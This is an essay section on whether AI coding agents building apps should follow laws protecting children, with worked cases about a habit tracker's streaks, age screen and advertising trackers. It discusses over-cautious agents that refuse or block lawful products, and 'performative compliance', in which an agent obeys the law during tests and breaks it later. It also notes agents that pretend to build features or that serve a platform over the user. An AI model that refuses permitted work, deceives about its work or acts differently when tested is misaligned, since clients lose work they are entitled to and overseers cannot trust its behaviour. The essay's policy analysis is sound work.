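### Should the agent itself follow the law?

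A human agent, such as an employee or a broker, owes loyalty to the person they act for, but that person's authority "never supersedes the law", as Riedl and Desai (2025) write in *AI Agents and the Law*. Human agents have a personal reason to respect this limit that software lacks, because they can face fines or prison.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose that developers make up for this by designing agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the client. They warn of "AI henchmen", which serve a client regardless of the law and which some customers might prefer to buy. They also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025) summarises their argument in *The Law-Following AI Framework*.

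*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), to which O'Keefe also contributed, makes a broader version of the argument. It suggests that an AI system could follow the rules that would apply to a human in its place, whether or not those rules legally bind it. The main reason it gives is legitimacy, because legislators answer to the public, while companies that write rules for their own models do not. Law also has established ways to resolve conflicts between rules and to adapt as circumstances change. The paper calls legal compliance a "lower bound", to which developers should add other safeguards.

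Child design duties fit this argument less well than the paper's own examples, which include a coding agent that refuses to hack a computer illegally and a system that respects copyright when it builds a website. In those examples, the agent itself would break the law by hacking or infringing copyright. But a human freelancer who builds public profiles for a client usually does not breach a design code, because the code binds the client. An agent that followed only the rules for a human in its position could therefore build almost anything the code prohibits.

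To cover design duties, the agent would also need a rule against helping a client break the law. The American Bar Association's model rules contain a limited version of this rule, which forbids a lawyer from assisting with conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. Most COPPA violations are neither, so an agent that refused to help with them would be stricter than a lawyer has to be.

The case for such a rule is stronger when no one is supervising the agent. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes a founder who gives AI agents their initial instructions and then leaves them to research the market and build a prototype. If the agents break the law, the founder may not know, and a court may struggle to hold the founder responsible. A client who types one sentence and publishes the result is in much the same position.

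### Objections

**The law is often unclear.** South Carolina requires reasonable care to prevent "severe emotional distress", but people could disagree about whether losing a 60-day streak causes it. Goodwin expects the state's duty of care to attract legal challenges. If an agent treated every such duty as settled, it would refuse to build features that a court might later allow. This objection is weak where the rules are clear, as with COPPA's requirement of parental consent.

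**Agents misread the law.** Kim and colleagues' tests showed that a model can raise many false alarms, and a client without a lawyer may be unable to correct them. This is a good reason to prefer warnings over refusals, because the client can ignore a mistaken warning.

The argument that clients have a right to take legal risks is persuasive when the client bears the risk. Businesses often act before the law is settled, and the bar association's rules let lawyers help a client test a law's validity in good faith. If the owner of a tax calculator refuses to request California's age signal, for example, the owner would probably face a fine. The argument is much weaker when a 9-year-old bears the risk, because the child never agreed to it.

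**Over-cautious agents would block lawful products.** Kilpatrick Townsend predicts that companies are more likely to withdraw their services than to comply with South Carolina's Act as it stands. An agent that refused whenever children might be involved would similarly block maths games and bullying helplines. The client could also switch to a less careful agent, which might leave children less protected than a compromise would have.

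Hernandez Delgado raises two further problems. An agent might satisfy a law's wording while defeating its purpose, for example by adding an age screen that starts at an adult birth year. But an agent that follows the law's purpose has to make the value judgements that following the law was supposed to avoid.

The other problem is "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it later. Testing the finished app helps because it doesn't rely on the agent's account of its own behaviour, but it can't show what the agent will do to the next version.

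These objections are strong enough to reject a rule that agents should refuse to build whatever they suspect is illegal. They are much weaker against a narrower rule that agents should not build features that clearly break a law in force and could seriously harm children.

### Five ways to respond

The right response depends on how clear the duty is and how serious the harm could be. The agent can add most protections without arguing with the client.

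| Response | When it fits | Habit tracker example |
|---|---|---|
| Build it silently | The client has no plausible reason to object | Leave out a location permission that no feature uses |
| Build it and say so | The client will notice, and can reasonably want something else | "New profiles are private. Users can change this in settings." |
| Ask | The client knows a fact that would change the design | "Should users chat only with people they invite, or with anyone?" |
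| Warn and record the choice | The duty is unclear, or the harm is modest or falls mainly on the client | The client wants streaks to reset to zero |
| Decline the feature | The duty is clear and the harm to children could be serious | The client wants to remove the age screen and keep the advertising trackers |

"Silently" means without interrupting the client. The agent should still list the change in the project's history, where the client can find and reverse it.

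Serious harm can justify declining a request even where the law is unclear. Suppose a client wants adult strangers to be able to send private messages to 9-year-olds, and the agent can't tell whether any statute forbids it. The agent should offer to build messaging between approved friends instead, and decline to build the original version if the client rejects that.

The agent should apply the same standard however hard the client pushes, because experiments show that commercial goals and hurried instructions can change what agents build.

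### Warning and recording: the streak

Suppose the agent builds a streak that pauses on missed days, but the client says it has to reset to zero because that's what brings people back. The duty here is unclear, so the agent can explain the concern in two sentences, offer the pausing version once more, and then build what the client wants.

It should also leave a short record in the project:

```text
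Date:      5 December 2026
Request:   Reset the streak to zero after a missed day
Concern:   May pressure children to use the app every day
Rules:     UK Children's Code, standard 5
           Vermont rule on compulsive design (proposed)
Offered:   A streak that pauses on missed days
Decision:  Reset to zero, approved by the founder
Built:     Reset to zero, with a setting that pauses it
Review:    When Vermont publishes its final rule
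```

The next agent to work on the app can read this record instead of repeating the warning. The company can also use it in its UK impact assessment.

A record of the warning can also hurt the client. South Carolina's Act doesn't define "wilful and wanton", but courts generally use such words to mean conscious disregard of a duty or of other people's safety. It is easier to accuse an employee of such disregard if they overrode a written warning than if they never saw one. Some clients may therefore prefer an agent that doesn't warn them. The agent should still do so, because silence would leave the children at risk and the client unable to make an informed choice. It should tell the client that the record exists, and ask for approval from someone with the authority to accept the risk.

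### Declining: the age screen and the trackers

Suppose the client now advertises the habit tracker to families as a bedtime routine, which makes it a mixed-audience product under COPPA. The app asks each user's age before it starts an advertising SDK. The client writes, "Half our users leave at the age question. Remove it, but keep the ad trackers."

Either change could be lawful alone. But without the age question, the app must treat every user as a child under 13. The trackers would then collect children's identifiers for behavioural advertising without a parent's consent, which COPPA clearly prohibits. The harm is also hard to undo, because the client can't reliably retrieve data that an advertising company has already received.

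The request could also create a risk in South Carolina, because revenue from the trackers could bring even this small company under the state's code. The code bars covered companies from facilitating targeted advertising to minors. If a company has assigned a user an age for advertising, the code treats the company as having actual knowledge of that age, so the trackers could supply evidence of which users are minors. The two founders could then be personally liable if they knowingly ignored the ban.

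The agent should decline only the combination, and offer the client lawful alternatives:

- **No age question and no trackers:** every user sees advertisements based on the screen's content.
- **A shorter age question:** the trackers start only for users who say they are 18 or over, and only after any consent that local law requires.
- **No age question, with parental consent:** the trackers stay off until the app has a parent's consent for that user. This would be impractical for most adults.

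The answer would be different for the original tracker, which the client aimed at office workers. The agent could remove the question from that general-audience app if the company didn't already know that children used it. It would still need to warn the client that the UK code limits profiling and that British users have to consent to advertising trackers.

A client might also split the request, asking the agent to remove the age question on Monday and add trackers on Friday. Each instruction would look harmless on its own, so the agent has to check the product that would result from both. A protected test could fail whenever the advertising SDK starts before the user has given an adult age.

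When the agent declines a request, it should say whether the obstacle is a law, a company's policy or its own judgement. It would be false to tell a client that using Gemini in an app for teenagers is illegal, because the ban comes from Google's contract. Riedl and Desai warn that a platform can influence an agent to put the platform's interests ahead of the user's. Such influence would be hard to detect if the agent appealed vaguely to "compliance".

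The agent shouldn't pretend to install the trackers, since the client would then make business decisions based on false information. It also shouldn't report the client to a regulator on its own initiative, because it may have misunderstood the law or the facts, and the client would have had no chance to correct it. The agent can still build the rest of the app.

A client who can edit the code can still delete the age screen. The company hosting the app may then be better able to act than the agent. Lovable prohibits illegal use of its services and can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes the customer has materially breached its terms.
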